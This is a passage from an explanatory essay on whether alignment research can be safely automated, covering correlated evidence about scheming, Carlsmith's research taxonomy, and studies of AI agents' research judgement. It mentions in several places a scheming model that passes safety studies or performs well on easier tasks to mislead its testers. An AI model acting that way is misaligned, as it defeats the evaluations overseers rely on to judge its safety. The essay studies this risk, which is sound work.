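Bowkis and colleagues explain the third premise by imagining ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong. The paper gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate how much this matters.

Suppose that there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming before anyone tests it. A safe model passes every study, and a scheming model passes any one study half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming model will pass all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is

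0.2 × 0.001 / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%

Now suppose that the studies share an assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming model passes every study if the assumption is false. Each study alone is as strong as before, because a scheming model still passes it half the time overall. But a scheming model now passes all ten about 10% of the time, so if a model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming is about 2.4%.

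| Studies passed | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 2.4% |

Because the ten studies share an assumption, they are worth only about 3.3 independent ones, and another 90 of the same kind would add almost nothing. Someone who treated the ten as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100, even though no single study contained a mistake.

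Human researchers have this problem too, because those in the same field share assumptions and methods. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse for AI agents, which can share weights, training data and the biases of a common reward model. They don't measure this, but the finding that nine judge models were worth only about two independent votes makes it plausible.

An assessor who knew about the shared assumption could allow for it or test it directly. The paper mentions Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which, as one way to keep track of such dependencies. The networks help only with dependencies someone has noticed, and someone still has to choose the 10%. Reading only a few key papers would simplify the dependencies, but if an agent picks the papers, the assessment relies on the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

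Breaking the assessment into smaller questions, as debate does, runs into similar trouble. Experts may still disagree about a smaller question, such as "How relevant is this experiment to whether the next model is scheming?" The answers are also correlated probabilities, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method combines them satisfactorily.

### When trying it out is unsafe

Science often recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. The fourth premise is that alignment research can't rely on this, and *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by Charlie Griffin for colleagues at the institute, explains why. More direct feedback is often less safe. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish harms nobody but may not predict what it does in the body.

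Research that makes AI more capable allows useful compromises between direct feedback and risk. A developer could train an agent to make money in a simulated market, then with a real trading account, and then by running a company. Each step gives more direct feedback but carries more financial and legal risk, though a failure is usually survivable. Even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good, eventually has an answer in benchmark results.

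Alignment research may have no such middle ground. The direct way to test whether a superintelligent model is safe is to deploy it, and if it turns out to be unsafe, the company may not get another attempt. Rewarding research that looks good to human reviewers avoids that danger, but the reviewers may be wrong. If alignment research remains harder to grade than capabilities research, models could get better at making AI more capable much faster than they get better at making it safe.

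How serious this is depends on how suddenly models change. If each generation differs only a little from the last, we can learn a lot about the next model by testing the current one, and early failures are likely to be small. Griffin's note lists this among the questions people disagree about. One reader replied that progress has so far been rapid but continuous. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model could still cross an important threshold while its ability rises smoothly.

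### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He wrote the essay in April 2025, so it isn't a reply to Bowkis and colleagues, but it answers much of their argument. Carlsmith is a philosopher and now works at Anthropic. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- **"Number go up"** research tries to improve a clear measurement, such as how well a model predicts text.
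- **Normal science** involves questions of interpretation, such as whether a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments or mathematics constrain the answers.
- **Conceptual research** has neither kind of check when people need to evaluate it, so they can only think and argue about it.

This scheme classifies research by how it can be checked, not by the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because people could test its predictions. A forecast about the next century has a true answer, but nobody can look it up today, so the forecast counts as conceptual research.

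Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research, where disagreements can last for centuries. A lot of alignment research is normal science. In one of his examples, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Other researchers can repeat and vary that experiment and test rival explanations, often faster and more cheaply than biologists can with theirs.

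He therefore suggests automating empirical work first and using a great deal of it to learn how to evaluate the rest. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory, would then try to reproduce the results with the model's help. Or researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people find the mistakes.

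Some of this depends on skill carrying over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they can't. Carlsmith proposes studying this by training a model on problems of difficulty level 1 and testing it on level 2, where people can still grade the answers. Good results on level 2 would be some evidence about level 3, where they can't. He writes that training on checkable tasks until a model becomes good at everything might work, but it might require a much more powerful model, which would be more likely to scheme. A scheming model could also do well on the easier levels to mislead the people testing it.

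Models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this improvement needn't have carried over from maths or code. People can recognise good writing fairly reliably, so developers can train on their feedback directly. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that proxies solve the problem. For example, developers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would then be good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model will learn to predict a bad measurement.

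### Does the skill carry over?

On alignment problems with a clear score, agents already do very well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The measure is

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score after ideal training − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 and ideal training would bring the student to 80, a student that reaches 70 has recovered half the gap. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers recovered 23% of the gap after a week of work on the most promising earlier methods. Claude agents recovered 97% after five more days, for about $18,000.

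In August 2026, Anthropic reported a broader test in which agents worked on ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents' methods raised scores on safety benchmarks more than experienced researchers' ideas did, and they still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This supports Carlsmith's optimism about empirical work. But people had already chosen the measurements, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The results are also consistent with the concern of Bowkis and colleagues, who worry about judging whether a better score means a safer model.

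Choosing experiments is a step closer to that judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time more efficiently than the best human experts. They estimate that models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, so models are mainly getting to good results sooner.

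Models have also become better at predicting what an experiment will show. Jaffe and Sherburn compared their predictions on 1,173 experiments with a rule that the next score will equal the last one. The best models have closed about half the gap between that rule's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. When the researchers hid the scoring method, the models usually built their own tests as proxies. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden test would contain. The older Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the hidden scores poorly. Choosing a good proxy is one of the fuzzy tasks in alignment research, so this is a small but encouraging sign.

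Results differ when agents have to decide what is worth studying. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, an agent proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would reach a threshold the agent had set, and ranked them. Another agent then attempted all five, and three judge models assessed the results.

The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but the agents were much worse at predicting which ones these would be. Their first choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. Their predictions were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that hadn't done the background reading. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so they had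 little reason to rank carefully, and judge models have biases. Still, if agents can propose good experiments but can't tell which are best, someone else has to do the hardest part of choosing.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by language models with work that researchers published in 2026. The models had access only to papers up to 2025. They reached about 18% of the human level at matching the researchers' ideas. They often chose the same topics and general methods as the researchers, but rarely the same specific approach. This is weak evidence of poor judgement, since a model could propose something better than what people chose to do.

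Baig and colleagues ran the test closest to alignment research itself, a comparison of safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, while another researcher would match them an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, despite being among the best models on general benchmarks for agents, which suggests that skill on those benchmarks doesn't easily carry over to judging safety proposals.

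Part of the shortfall may come from models misunderstanding the task. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write each proposal in response to a question, and the models under test gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs. Fable 5's accuracy also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

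The human judgements are also unreliable. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, they agreed on 68% of the judgements they felt strongly about, and the 77% figure covers only those pairs where the difference in scores was also large. Some of the original disagreement arose because people misread a proposal, and some because they disagreed about which techniques would work. So even experienced alignment researchers often can't say which of two ordinary proposals is better. This is stronger support for the first premise of Bowkis and colleagues than the aether example.

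AI companies seem to recognise the difference between doing research and directing it. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment of AI agents inside four leading companies. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the assessment and saw no sign that these companies were letting agents set research priorities or budgets.

These results suggest that skill in maths and code does carry over to judgement, but slowly and unevenly. In 2025, trained "thinking" hardly improved models' ratings of philosophical arguments, yet scores for conceptual reasoning have risen steadily across newer models. When Epoch AI graded real work by hand, it found a wide gap between two models that were about equal on benchmarks. A company therefore can't infer how good a model's judgement is from its results in maths and code. It has to test judgement separately, which is difficult for the same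 reasons that the work can't be verified.

### Where the two sides disagree

Carlsmith and the institute's researchers agree that human approval is an inadequate guide for the hardest work. Both want to test agents on finished research whose results the agents haven't seen. Carlsmith also accepts that a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence.

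Researchers disagree about how much of alignment research depends on conceptual judgements that can't be checked. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system that can do alignment research as well as the best humans will mostly take more experiments of the present kind. People might then manage the remaining conceptual work without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues find fuzzy judgements even in routine experiments, for instance in deciding which bad behaviours to look for. A useful test would be to have several teams independently estimate the risk from the same model using the same experimental results. The conceptual work would look manageable if their estimates were close, but not if one team said 0.02% and another 2.4%. Close estimates could also come from a shared mistake.

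They also disagree about extrapolation. Carlsmith treats success at level 2 as useful evidence about level 3, while Bowkis and colleagues find it hard to trust without either a good theory of how models generalise or a way to check the level 3 answers. To help test this, experimenters could give agents a set of studies on a question that has since been settled and ask for a probability. Some sets would contain studies with a shared flaw that nobody points out. If agents trained only on checkable tasks gave well-calibrated answers across many fields, the institute's argument would be much weaker. Carlsmith's would be weaker if the agents were overconfident whenever the studies shared a flaw, or if reviewers with AI assistance kept missing planted mistakes.

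Such a test would have to be large. If agents declared a set of claims practically certain but 2.4% were false, experimenters would need about 125 independent cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Settled questions from fields like physics or psychology might supply that many. Few would closely resemble the question of whether a new and more capable model is scheming, so people would still have to judge how well the results apply to it.
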